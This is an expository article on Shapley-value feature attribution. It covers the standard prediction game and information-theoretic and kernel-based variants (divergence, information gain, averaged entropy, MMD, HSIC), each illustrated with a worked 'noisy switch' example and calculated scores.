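# Information-theoretic and kernel-based Shapley values for attributing model behaviour

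## What are Shapley values, entropy and kernels?

A Shapley value is one participant's share of a total that a group produced together. Lloyd Shapley published the rule for calculating these shares in 1953 as part of cooperative game theory, the study of how groups form and split what they earn. Machine-learning researchers have since used it to explain models, usually treating the model's input features as the participants and a prediction as the total. If a bank's model scores a loan application from income, debt and age, each feature's Shapley value is the number of points it added to or took off the applicant's score.

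Shapley values can divide totals other than a prediction, such as the uncertainty that the inputs remove about an outcome, or the strength of the statistical dependence between inputs and outcome. Information theory provides measures of this kind, including entropy, divergence and mutual information. Kernel methods provide others by comparing probability distributions through average similarities between points.

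### Dividing a total among players

A cooperative game consists of d players and a rule v that assigns a number v(S) to every group, or coalition, S of players, including the empty group. The number v(S) is the coalition value, and the rule itself goes by the names value function and characteristic function. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the example of a company whose daily profit depends on which employees turn up. One employee's effect on the profit depends on who else is there, so no single comparison measures it. For any given group, though, there is a definite marginal contribution: v(S with j added) minus v(S), the change in coalition value when player j joins group S. The Shapley value of player j is a weighted average of these changes over all groups S that lack j:

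φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of players in S. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains the factorials by putting the players in a random order, with every order equally likely. The weight of S is the probability that exactly the members of S come before j, so the Shapley value is the average change j makes when it joins the players before it. With three players, the empty group has weight 1/3, each of the two single-player groups has 1/6, and the pair has 1/3. Every group size has the same total weight. The Banzhaf value instead gives every group the same weight, whatever its size.

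The usual case for Shapley's weights rests on four axioms. Efficiency requires the shares to sum to v(all players) minus v(no players). Symmetry gives equal shares to two players who make the same marginal contribution to every group that contains neither of them. The null-player axiom gives zero to a player who never changes the coalition value. Linearity requires that if one game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's share in it is the same weighted sum of that player's shares in the two.

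Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. To see why, take a group T and a game that is worth 1 to any coalition containing all of T and 0 to any other. Players outside T change nothing, so they get zero. The members of T are interchangeable, so each gets 1/|T|. Every game that gives the empty group zero is a weighted sum of such games, one for each non-empty T, so linearity determines the players' values in all of them. This form of the theorem requires the axioms to hold across all games, which is odd if one only cares about a particular game v. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that it is enough to impose them on the sums and differences of v's subgames.

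All of these steps take v as given. Chen and colleagues point out that a machine-learning model is not itself a cooperative game. A model takes a full list of feature values and a game takes a set of players, so someone has to build the game from the model. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) listed the ways researchers had done this and found that they give very different scores, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". "Meaningless" is slightly too strong, since the theorem still holds for each game separately. But the objection is fair against anyone who defends one particular set of scores by citing the axioms, because the axioms determine only how to divide v after someone has chosen it.

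Adding the same constant to every coalition value doesn't change any marginal contribution, so the Shapley values stay the same. Reversing the sign of v only reverses the sign of each Shapley value.

### The ordinary prediction game

The best-known game for explaining models comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who named the resulting scores SHAP values. Let f be the model and x the input to explain, and write x_S for the values that x has on the features in S. The coalition value is the average prediction among inputs that share those values:

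v(S, x) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

This value is the average prediction over the whole population when no features are present, and f(x) when all of them are. By efficiency, the scores sum to f(x) minus the average prediction.

Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so a game needs some way to fill in the absent features. The formula above uses conditional removal: it averages over values of the absent features that go with the present ones, in the proportions in which they occur together. Marginal removal averages over the absent features as they occur in the whole population, whatever the present ones are:

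v(S, x) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Lundberg and Lee defined their scores by conditional removal. Because conditional averages are hard to estimate, they approximated them by treating the features as independent, which is how marginal removal came to be widely used. Conditional removal is also called "observational", and marginal removal "interventional".

Marginal and conditional removal give the same scores when the features are independent, but they can differ when the features are dependent. Suppose the second feature is an exact copy of the first, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model outputs the first, so f(x) = x1. At the input (1,1), the prediction exceeds its average by 0.5. Marginal removal credits all 0.5 to the first feature. Conditional removal credits 0.25 to each, because knowing either feature reveals the other. The null-player axiom holds in both games. It applies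 only to players that never change v, and under conditional removal the second feature does change v, even though f doesn't use it. Researchers still disagree about which removal is right, and much of the dispute is about whether the scores should describe the model or the data.

A cruder option fills each absent feature with its value in a single reference input. Sarpong and Commey use the model f(x) = x1·x2 at the input (1,1) to show that changing the reference can change the scores, even though the model and prediction stay the same. With (0,0) as the reference, each feature scores 0.5. With (1,0), the first feature scores 0 and the second scores 1, since only the second differs from the reference.

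### A noisy switch

One small example can illustrate most of the quantities that follow. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits. The outcome Y equals X1 if X2 = 0, and is an independent fair coin flip if X2 = 1. Suppose the model outputs the exact probability f(x) = P(Y = 1 | x), which is 0 at (0,0), 1 at (1,0), and 0.5 whenever X2 = 1.

At the input (1,0) the coalition values are easy to find. With nothing known, the average prediction is 0.5. With only X1 = 1 known, it is the average of 1 and 0.5, or 0.75. With only X2 = 0 known, it is the average of 0 and 1, which is 0.5 again. With both known it is 1. Two players can arrive in two orders, so the score of X1 is the average of 0.75 − 0.5 and 1 − 0.5, which is 0.375. The score of X2 is the average of 0.5 − 0.5 and 1 − 0.75, which is 0.125. The same calculation covers the other inputs:

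| Input (x1, x2) | Nothing known | X1 known | X2 known | Both known | Score of X1 | Score of X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| (1,1) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| (0,0) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.125 |
| (0,1) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.125 | 0.125 |

At (1,1), the prediction equals the population average, so the scores must sum to zero, yet neither score is zero. X1 = 1 alone raises the prediction by 0.25, and X2 = 1 alone doesn't change it. Together they leave the prediction at the average, so their joint effect is −0.25, which the Shapley value splits equally between them. At (1,0), the joint effect is +0.25 and is also split equally. A Shapley value always combines a feature's separate effect with its share of the joint effects, and you can't tell from the score alone how much comes from each.

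All eight scores are local: each concerns one input x. A global score concerns the whole distribution of inputs. Averaging the local scores over all inputs gives zero for both features, because under conditional removal the average of v(S, x) is the mean prediction for every S. One remedy is to average the absolute values of the scores, which gives 0.25 for X1 and 0.125 for X2. Another is to define a game whose coalition value doesn't depend on x. SAGE, which Sarpong and Commey describe, does this by using the model's average loss over the data when only the features in S are available.

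X2 determines whether Y is predictable, even though it is the minor feature in these scores. When X2 = 0, knowing X1 makes Y certain, but when X2 = 1, no feature helps predict it. The ordinary game measures the level of the prediction, so uncertainty has to be measured another way.

### Entropy and information

Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. Pérez-Rosero, Salazar-Dubois and colleagues (2025), in *Notes on Kernel Methods*, define it as average surprise. The surprise of an outcome with probability p is −log p, so rarer outcomes are more surprising.

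H(Y) = −Σ_y p(y) log p(y)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.811 bits, and a certain outcome has 0. For continuous outcomes, an integral over the density replaces the sum. The result can be negative (a uniform variable on an interval of length one half has an entropy of −1 bit), so differences between such entropies are easier to interpret than the entropies themselves.

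The local conditional entropy, H(Y | x), is the entropy of the outcome Y when the input has the particular value x. The global conditional entropy, H(Y | X), is the average of the local one over all inputs. In the noisy-switch example, the local entropy is 0 bits at (1,0) and 1 bit at (1,1), and the global entropy given both features is 0.5 bits.

The difference between the two versions matters for attribution because extra information cannot increase uncertainty on average, but a particular fact can. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which X is 1 with probability 0.8, and Y is 1 with probability 0.75 if X = 1 and 0.5 if X = 0. Before X is observed, the entropy of Y is 0.881 bits. Observing X lowers it to 0.849 bits on average, but observing X = 0 raises it to 1 bit, because Y is then equally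 likely to be 0 or 1.

To compare two distributions p and q over the same outcomes, information theory uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(p || q) = Σ_y p(y) log [ p(y) / q(y) ]

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to record outcomes from a distribution p with a code designed for another distribution q. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and infinite if q rules out an outcome that can happen under p. It is not symmetric. If p is a fair coin and q is a coin that lands heads three times in four, the divergence is 0.208 bits, but swapping p and q gives 0.189 bits. Adding the entropy of p to the divergence gives the cross entropy, the average total number of bits needed to record an outcome from p with the code designed for q.

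Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

In the noisy-switch example, Y's two values are equally likely at first. Knowing only X1 makes one of them 75% likely, and which one depends on X1, so I(Y; X1) = 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits. Knowing only X2 leaves the two values equally likely, so I(Y; X2) = 0. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. It is also the KL divergence from the joint distribution of X and Y to the distribution they would have if they were independent and each kept its own frequencies.

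Conditional mutual information measures the same reduction when some other variable is already known:

I(Y; X2 | X1) = H(Y | X1) − H(Y | X1, X2)

Here that is 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. On its own, X2 carries no information about Y, but it adds 0.311 bits once X1 is known. Learning X1 and then X2 therefore gives 0.189 + 0.311 = 0.5 bits, the information that both features carry together. Learning them in the opposite order gives 0 for X2 and then 0.5 for X1. The total is the same but the division depends on the order, and Shapley values are meant to solve this problem. When v is an information quantity like this one, its marginal contributions are conditional mutual informations.

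### Kernels and distances between distributions

Entropies and divergences require probabilities or densities, which are hard to estimate when there are many continuous features. Kernels offer a way to avoid estimating them. A kernel is a symmetric function k(x, x') that scores the similarity of two points. It must also be positive definite, meaning that for any points x_1, ..., x_n and any real numbers c_1, ..., c_n, the sum of c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j) over all pairs is never negative. The standard example is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x'‖² / 2σ²). It equals 1 when the points are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate controlled by the bandwidth σ, which the user chooses.

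Because a kernel k is positive definite, there is always a map Φ from points to vectors such that k(x, x') is the inner product ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x')⟩. For example, when x and x' are numbers, the kernel (1 + xx')² expands to 1 + 2xx' + x²x'², which is the inner product of the vectors (1, √2·x, x²) and (1, √2·x', x'²). The space of these vectors is called the feature space, but its coordinates are not the input features that receive Shapley values. The Gaussian kernel's feature space has infinitely many dimensions, but a calculation that involves only inner products can use k directly without computing the vectors.

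A kernel has many possible feature spaces, and theoretical work usually uses one made of functions, called the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). A Hilbert space is a vector space with an inner product in which every sequence whose terms eventually get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. The RKHS represents the point x by the function k(x, ·), and the inner product of any function g in the space with k(x, ·) is g(x). Each positive definite kernel has exactly one RKHS.

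Once points are vectors, a whole distribution can become a vector too, by averaging. Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues (2016), in *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions*, review the uses of this average, the mean embedding:

μ_P = E[ k(ξ, ·) ], with ξ drawn from P

The kernel determines how much information about P the averaging preserves. The linear kernel xx' preserves only the mean, so it cannot distinguish a narrow distribution from a wide one with the same mean. The kernel (1 + xx')² preserves the mean and the variance. A characteristic kernel, such as the Gaussian kernel, gives every distribution a different embedding, so it preserves all the information about P.

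The distance between two embeddings is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Its square needs nothing except average kernel values:

MMD²(P, Q) = E k(ξ, ξ') − 2 E k(ξ, ζ) + E k(ζ, ζ')

where ξ and ξ' are independent draws from P, and ζ and ζ' are independent draws from Q. In words, it is the average similarity within P plus that within Q, minus twice the similarity across. The name comes from an equivalent definition: MMD is the largest gap between the averages of any one function under P and under Q, among functions of length at most 1 in the RKHS.

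A simple kernel equals 1 when two outcomes match and 0 when they differ. Two flips of a fair coin match with probability 0.5, two flips of the three-in-four coin match with probability 0.625, and one flip of each matches with probability 0.5. The squared MMD between the coins is therefore 0.5 + 0.625 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.125. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 on the values 0 and 1, it is about 0.049. Unlike a number of bits, an MMD can be interpreted only relative to its kernel, and the same is true of any score built on it.

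In return, MMD is easy to estimate. Given samples from P and Q, one averages the kernel over pairs of sample points, without fitting a density. Muandet and colleagues report that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n samples, regardless of the number of dimensions. They add that the constant can still depend on the dimension, and that statistical tests based on MMD lose power in high dimensions.

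MMD also leads to a measure of dependence. Da Veiga (2021), in *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects*, sets out the construction. Take a kernel k for the variable U and a kernel l for V, and use their product as a kernel for the pair. Then measure the squared MMD between the joint distribution of U and V and the distribution they would have if they were independent. The result is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC:

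HSIC(U, V) = E[ k(U, U') l(V, V') ] + E[ k(U, U') ] E[ l(V, V') ] − 2 E[ E_{U'} k(U, U') · E_{V'} l(V, V') ]

with (U', V') an independent copy of (U, V). The inner averages in the last term hold U and V fixed. HSIC is built the way mutual information is, with a kernel distance in place of the KL divergence. If both kernels are characteristic, it is zero only when the variables are independent.

In the noisy-switch example, with the match-or-differ kernel for both variables, the three terms for X1 and Y are 0.3125, 0.25 and −0.5, which sum to an HSIC of 0.0625. For X2 and Y, HSIC is 0. Mutual information was 0.189 bits for X1 and 0 for X2, so the two measures agree here about which feature matters on its own, although they have no common unit.

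### The other kernel

A popular program for estimating Shapley values has the name KernelSHAP, and its kernel has nothing to do with the ones above. Chau, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *RKHS-SHAP*, felt the need to say so in a footnote. The word refers to a set of weights in a regression. Lundberg and Lee proposed to fit the coalition values with a plain sum, a constant plus one coefficient for each player present, by least squares with this weight on each group S:

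weight(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of groups of that size. With exactly these weights, the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) notes that other weightings also yield recognisable coefficients, though different ones. With four players, a group of one or three has weight 0.25 and a pair has 0.125. The empty and full groups get infinite weight, which forces the fit to be exact there and so enforces efficiency. In practice a program can use a very large number instead; *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional Shapley values, mentions one million, and traces the regression form back to work from 1988.

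In the regression for the noisy switch at (1,0), the empty group fixes the constant at 0.5, and the full group requires the two coefficients to sum to 0.5. The groups {X1} and {X2} have coalition values of 0.75 and 0.5, so coefficients of 0.25 and 0 would fit them exactly, but these sum to 0.25. Because the two groups have equal weight, least squares splits the missing 0.25 evenly between the coefficients, which gives 0.375 and 0.125 as before.

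This saves no work for two players, but thirty players form about a billion groups, and a regression on a sample of them gives an estimate with far less computation. The weights apply to any v, whether it is a prediction, an entropy or an HSIC. One method can also involve both senses of "kernel". Chau and colleagues use mean embeddings to compute the coalition values of a kernel-based model, then use a KernelSHAP regression to turn those values into scores.

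## What do information-theoretic scores measure at a single input?

Let two features, X and Z, be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let the outcome Y be normal with mean X and variance Z². The best single prediction of Y is X, so the ordinary prediction game gives X the whole score and Z nothing at every input. But Z determines how uncertain that prediction is. At Z = 0.1, an interval that contains Y 95% of the time is about 0.4 wide, and at Z = 0.9 it is about 3.5 wide. Watson and colleagues use this case to argue that ordinary Shapley values miss most of the information a feature can provide about the outcome beyond its average.

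Z can get a score only if the coalition value depends on the whole distribution of Y. Researchers have proposed several such values, and the resulting scores for a feature can differ even in sign. The first few games below start from p(Y | x_S), the distribution someone would assign to Y after learning only the features in S. They use conditional removal, and logarithms are to base 2.

### Scoring the outcome that occurred

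If the true outcome y is available, the simplest choice is the log-probability that the known features give it:

v_L(S, x, y) = log p(y | x_S)

This is the log-loss game, since log loss is the same quantity with the sign reversed. When feature j joins S, it adds

log [ p(y | x_S, x_j) / p(y | x_S) ]

so a feature scores well if it makes the actual outcome less surprising. By efficiency, the scores sum to log [ p(y | x) / p(y) ], the pointwise mutual information between the outcome and the input. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that each coalition value is itself the pointwise mutual information between y and x_S, up to a constant, provided that removal is conditional. Ordinary mutual information cannot be negative, but the pointwise kind can. As *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018) explains, it is negative when an event lowers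 the probability of the outcome that then happens.

In the noisy-switch example at (1,1), Y is a coin flip. If it comes up 1, the log-probability of that outcome is −1 with nothing known, −0.415 with only X1 known, −1 with only X2 known and −1 with both known. X1 therefore scores 0.292 and X2 scores −0.292. If the coin comes up 0 instead, the log-probability with only X1 known falls to −2, and the scores become −0.5 and 0.5. The input and the model are the same in both cases, so the scores differ only because of the coin flip.

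That may be acceptable if the aim is to explain why a model did well or badly on a particular case. Watson and colleagues object that true outcomes are often unavailable when someone wants an explanation. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) describe a subtler problem, which they call label leakage. Suppose that a reader at (1,1) sees only the feature with the higher log-loss score. When Y = 1, that feature is X1, and the reader gives Y = 1 a probability of 75%. When Y = 0, it is X2, and the reader gives each outcome 50%. On average over the two outcomes, the reader gives the truth a log-probability of −0.708, compared with −1 for someone who sees both features. One feature seems to predict better than two only because the true outcome influenced which one the reader saw.

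Jethani and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hospital discharge summary that says a patient "denies chest pain". The full text might imply a 55% chance of readmission, but a highlighted version that omits "denies" might make it look like 80%. Explaining the model's predicted class instead of the true one stops the true label from leaking on average, but the explanation can still omit evidence against the predicted class and make that class look more likely than it is.

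### Closeness to the full prediction

Their remedy, SHAP-KL, compares the prediction from a group of features with the prediction from all of them. This is the divergence game:

v_KL(S, x) = −KL( p(Y | x) || p(Y | x_S) )

The value is zero when the features in S already give the full prediction, and negative otherwise. Jethani and colleagues chose it because of how they test explanations. They reveal only the top k per cent of features for each input, measure the log-probability of the true labels, and repeat this for every k. They prove that, among rankings made without the labels, the best one minimises the average KL divergence from the full prediction to the prediction from the top features. SHAP-KL doesn't minimise this average directly, because the test uses a series of feature groups that each contain the one before, while the Shapley value averages over all groups.

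The divergence expands into two averages, both over outcomes Y drawn from the full prediction p(Y | x):

KL( p(Y | x) || p(Y | x_S) ) = E[ log p(Y | x) ] − E[ log p(Y | x_S) ]

The first average is the same for every S, so it cancels when one coalition value is subtracted from another. The marginal contribution of feature j is therefore

E[ log p(Y | x_S, x_j) − log p(Y | x_S) ], with Y drawn from p(Y | x)

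This is the log-loss contribution, averaged over outcomes using the full prediction's probabilities. Because Shapley values are linear, they are the same averages of the log-loss scores. At (1,1), the two outcomes are equally likely, so X1 scores the average of 0.292 and −0.5, which is −0.104, and X2 scores 0.104. At (1,0), Y is certain to be 1. The coalition values are −1 with nothing known, −0.415 with X1, −1 with X2 and 0 with both, so X1 scores 0.792 and X2 scores 0.208.

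The full group has a coalition value of zero and the empty group has −KL(p(Y|x) || p(Y)), so the scores sum to

KL( p(Y | x) || p(Y) )

The scores at a single input add up to the distance, in bits, from what one would believe knowing none of the features to what one believes knowing all of them. This sum can't be negative, although individual scores can.

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, had earlier proposed a game that uses cross entropy instead:

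v_CE(S, x) = E[ log p(Y | x_S) ], with Y drawn from p(Y | x)

This is minus the average number of bits needed to record the model's output with a code designed for someone who knows only x_S. v_CE equals v_KL minus H(Y | x), and H(Y | x) doesn't depend on S, so the two games give identical scores, as Watson and colleagues point out. At (1,1), for example, the values are 0, −0.208, 0 and 0 in the divergence game, and −1, −1.208, −1 and −1 in the cross-entropy game.

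The cross entropy rises when the prediction from x_S is too vague, and also when it is more confident than the full prediction justifies. Chen, Song and colleagues describe the number of bits as larger when the prediction from x_S is closer to uniform, which is often but not always true. At (1,1), the full prediction is a fair coin, but the prediction from X1 alone is 75 to 25. Recording a fair coin with a code designed for those odds takes 1.208 bits, while a code designed for a uniform prediction takes only 1.

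The same paper defines a variant for users who care only about the predicted class. It replaces p(Y | x) with a distribution that puts all the probability on that class, so the coalition value becomes the log-probability of the predicted class given x_S. This variant again has the problem of overstated confidence.

### How much certainty a feature adds

Watson and colleagues propose measuring the uncertainty of each partial prediction directly. Their information-gain game uses the negative entropy:

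v_IG(S, x) = −H(Y | x_S)

The marginal contribution of feature j is the fall in entropy when its value becomes known:

H(Y | x_S) − H(Y | x_S, x_j)

The scores sum to H(Y) − H(Y | x), the reduction in uncertainty from knowing the whole input. Users who prefer positive scores for features that increase uncertainty can instead use H(Y | x_S) as the coalition value, which reverses the sign of every score.

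Watson and colleagues write the marginal contribution as a local conditional mutual information, I(Y; x_j | x_S). The last step of their proof equates this quantity with an integral that can never be negative. That step must be wrong, because the entropy difference can be negative, as in the noisy switch example below. The entropy difference is the correct formula to compute.

At (1,0), the coalition values are −1 with neither feature known, −0.811 with X1, −1 with X2 and 0 with both. The scores are 0.594 for X1 and 0.406 for X2, so X2's score is about twice the 0.208 it gets in the divergence game. At (1,1), the value with both features known is −1 instead of 0, and the scores become 0.094 for X1 and −0.094 for X2. In the divergence game they were −0.104 and 0.104, so each feature's score has the opposite sign in the two games.

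The disagreement comes from the group that contains only X1. Someone who knows that X1 = 1 gives Y = 1 a probability of 75%. Both games can evaluate this belief by an average log-probability, but they average over different distributions of Y:

- The information-gain game uses the partial belief itself, so the value is 0.75 × (−0.415) + 0.25 × (−2) = −0.811.
- The cross-entropy form of the divergence game uses the full prediction, which is 50 to 50, so the value is 0.5 × (−0.415) + 0.5 × (−2) = −1.208.

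Both games give −1 to knowing nothing. Learning X1 first therefore adds 0.189 bits in one game and takes away 0.208 in the other.

The information-gain game measures how certain one becomes about Y, and the divergence game measures how close one comes to the full prediction. At (1,1), learning that X1 = 1 makes one more certain that Y = 1, but this extra certainty is unjustified because X1 has no influence on Y when X2 = 1. Learning X2 removes the extra certainty, which lowers X2's score in the information-gain game and raises it in the divergence game.

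The choice between the two scores affects which feature an explanation should highlight. At (1,1), the top feature by information gain is X1, and a reader who sees only X1 overestimates the chance that Y = 1. The top feature by divergence is X2, which alone gives the reader the same 50% as the full model. The divergence game is therefore better for a short explanation meant to give the reader the right probability. It is less suitable for finding which facts made the outcome unpredictable, because it gives X2 a positive score for moving the probability to 50%.

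Opposite signs are common when the truth seemed unlikely. *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task*, a study of how nerve cells represent stimuli, describes this effect. When most of the probability is on a few common stimuli, weak evidence for a rare one that is actually present first makes the overall belief more uncertain, but also more accurate, because it raises the probability of the true stimulus. Suppose there are only two possibilities, and the probability of the true one rises from 10% to 50%. The entropy increases from 0.469 bits to 1 bit, so the information gain is −0.531 bits, but the log-probability of the truth rises by 2.32 bits.

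### Why a fact can carry negative information

Observing a particular value can raise uncertainty about Y even though observations lower it on average, as the earlier example from Watson and colleagues showed. This happens because the distribution of Y before the observation is a mixture of the distributions that would follow each possible value. The entropy of a mixture is at least the average entropy of its components, but it can be lower than the entropy of an individual component.

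This happens in the normal case at the start of this section. Before any observation, Y has a variance of 5/12, so its entropy is at most 1.42 bits, the entropy of a normal variable with that variance. At Z = 0.9, the entropy of Y given both features is 1.90 bits. The information-gain scores of X and Z must therefore sum to −0.48 or less, because Y is less predictable at this input than it was before any observation. The divergence game's scores cannot sum to less than zero at any input.

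Negative scores are reasonable if "information" means a reduction in uncertainty, but they seem strange if it means the amount learned, since anyone who finds out that Z = 0.9 has learned something about Y.

### Two measures with similar names

Information theorists and neuroscientists knew about this choice long before anyone applied it to Shapley values. In *A Practical & Unified Notation for Information-Theoretic Quantities in ML*, Kirsch and Gal (2021) call the reduction in entropy from one observation its information gain, which is the total in the information-gain game. They call the KL divergence from the old belief to the new one its surprise, which is the total in the divergence game. The names are easy to confuse, and they cite a well-known machine-learning paper that calls the surprise an information gain.

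Averaged over all inputs, both totals equal the mutual information, which can also be divided among features across a population. At a single input, the two totals are equal if all outcomes were equally likely to begin with. That is why they match in the noisy-switch example, at 1 bit for (1,0) and 0 bits for (1,1), even though the individual scores differ.

The totals can have opposite signs when the starting probabilities are unequal. In the earlier example from Watson and colleagues, Y has a 70% chance of being 1 before X is observed and a 50% chance after X = 0. The information gain from X = 0 is −0.119 bits and the surprise is 0.126 bits. Since X is the only feature, these are also its scores in the two games. When X = 1, the chance rises from 70% to 75%. The information gain is 0.070 bits, but the surprise is only 0.009 bits because the probability changes so little.

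The two measures also behave differently when observations arrive one after another. Kirsch and Gal show that the information gain from two observations is the gain from the first plus the further gain from the second. Surprises don't add up this way, as the noisy-switch example shows at (1,1). Learning X1 = 1 moves the belief in Y = 1 from 50% to 75%, a surprise of 0.189 bits. Learning X2 = 1 then moves it back to 50%, a surprise of 0.208 bits. The surprise from both observations together is zero, since the belief ends where it began. The information gains are 0.189 and −0.189 bits, which sum to zero.

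For Shapley values, the contributions must add up to the same total in whatever order the features join. The divergence game ensures this by measuring each step against the full prediction, so learning X1 first contributes −0.208 rather than the surprise of 0.189. Every contribution therefore depends on features that haven't joined the group yet. In the information-gain game, a contribution depends only on the beliefs just before and just after the feature joins.

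Bezzi, in *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus*, compares four ways to measure the information in one stimulus, including surprise and the reduction in entropy. Bezzi also reports a 1999 result by DeWeese and Meister. Among measures that average to the mutual information, only surprise is never negative and only the reduction in entropy is fully additive, so no such measure has both properties.

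Bezzi's example is a place cell, a nerve cell in a rat's brain that fires when the rat is in one particular part of its environment. In the model, the cell's firing rate varies around 20 spikes per second in that place and is exactly zero everywhere else. The cell's own place is by far the most informative location when measured by surprise, but the least informative when measured by entropy reduction, because it is the only place where the firing rate is uncertain. Bezzi concludes that neither measure is right in general and that the choice depends on what one wants to study.

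### Uncertainty compared with the average input

All the games so far evaluate the belief of someone who lacks some of the features, so they include uncertainty that exists only because of the missing knowledge. A user might want to know something else: why is the full model unusually uncertain about this case? The averaged-entropy game fits that question better. It first computes the entropy of the full model's prediction at every complete input, then averages over the absent features:

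v_H*(S, x) = E[ H(Y | X) | X_S = x_S ]

Inside the average, H(Y | X) means the local entropy at whichever complete input X turns out to be. This is the ordinary prediction game with the model's output replaced by its predictive entropy. A feature's marginal contribution is the change in expected entropy when its value becomes known. The scores sum to

H(Y | x) − H(Y | X)

where H(Y | X) now has its usual meaning, the average of the local entropy over all inputs. Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, explain how to read the signs: a positive score means that the feature makes the prediction more uncertain than the population average, and a negative score means the reverse. The direction is thus opposite to that of the information-gain game, in which positive scores mean more certainty.

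Koenen and colleagues write v_H for this game, but Watson and colleagues use v_H for the plain entropy H(Y | x_S) and add the star for the averaged version, which they use in all their experiments. The averaged version is also more convenient because it requires only the full model's predictive distribution, not a separate one for every group of features.

In the noisy-switch example, the full model's entropy is 0 bits when X2 = 0 and 1 bit when X2 = 1, whatever the value of X1. The average is 0.5. X2 therefore scores −0.5 at (1,0) and 0.5 at (1,1), and X1 scores zero at both. The results for all three games, in bits, are:

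| Game | X1 at (1,0) | X2 at (1,0) | X1 at (1,1) | X2 at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 0.792 | 0.208 | −0.104 | 0.104 |
| Information gain | 0.594 | 0.406 | 0.094 | −0.094 |
| Averaged entropy | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The other two inputs, (0,0) and (0,1), have the same scores as (1,0) and (1,1) respectively, because changing X1 from 1 to 0 swaps the roles of Y = 0 and Y = 1 but leaves every entropy and divergence the same.

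At (1,0), X1 is the feature that reveals Y's value, and it has the highest score in the first two games. It scores zero in the third because the model would have been equally certain if X1 had been 0. Watson and colleagues show that, for any group S, the plain entropy H(Y | x_S) exceeds the averaged entropy v_H*(S, x) by the average amount of information that the absent features would still provide about Y. For example, given only X2 = 0, the plain entropy is 1 bit and the averaged entropy is 0, because learning X1 would supply the missing bit. Given only X2 = 1, both are 1 bit, because learning X1 would not help. The gap is never negative, and it is zero when all the features are present.

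### Features that move only the mean

In the normal case from the start of this section, the averaged-entropy game gives the opposite result to the ordinary game. The entropy of a normal variable with standard deviation σ is

½ log(2πe σ²)

The mean doesn't appear in the formula, so given both features, the entropy of Y is log Z plus a constant of 2.05 bits, and X has no effect on it. The average of log Z over the interval from 0 to 1 is −1.44, so Z scores log Z + 1.44 and X scores zero. The score of Z is −1.88 bits at Z = 0.1 and 1.29 bits at Z = 0.9. It is zero at Z = 0.37, where the entropy equals its average. Koenen and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with normally distributed outcomes, in which the feature that controlled only the mean scored zero.

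The mean does matter in the other games. Take a single feature X that is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let Y be X plus independent normal noise of variance 1. Every value of X leaves the same uncertainty about Y, so the averaged-entropy score is always zero. But knowing X reduces the variance of Y from 2 to 1, so the information-gain score is 0.5 bits at every input.

The divergence score rises from 0.14 bits at X = 0 to 0.5 bits at X = 1 and 1.58 bits at X = 2, because a more extreme value of X moves the prediction further from where it started. In this example, a large divergence score can simply mean that the prediction is unusual, even though its uncertainty is the same at every input.

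When the variance also changes, the information in the mean depends on the variance. In the original case with X and Z, if Z is already known to be 0.01, learning X reduces the entropy of Y by about 4.6 bits, because Y is almost equal to X. If Z is close to 1, learning X reduces the entropy by only about 0.06 bits, because the noise is much larger than any difference X could make. The information-gain game divides this joint effect between the two features, so the score of X at a given input depends partly on the value of Z. The averaged-entropy game has no joint effect to divide here and gives the whole score to Z.

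How cleanly the mean separates from uncertainty depends on the kind of outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, the mean is the probability of "yes", which also determines the entropy. A feature that raises the probability from 50% to 90% also lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.469. In the noisy-switch example, X1 changes the mean without changing the entropy only because it moves the prediction between 0 and 1, which have the same entropy. In tests on images of handwritten digits, Watson and colleagues found that ordinary and entropy scores were closely related when the model chose between two digits. The relationship was less clear with all ten digits, where many different changes in the probabilities can leave the entropy the same.

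## How is shared information divided across a whole population?

A feature can have a positive score at one input and a negative score at the next. To describe its role across the whole population, the mutual-information game uses a coalition value that doesn't depend on the input, the average amount of information that a group of features carries about the outcome:

v(S) = I(Y; X_S)

When feature j joins the group S, it adds the conditional mutual information I(Y; X_j | X_S). This is never negative, so no feature can have a negative score. The scores sum to I(Y; X), the information about Y in all the features together.

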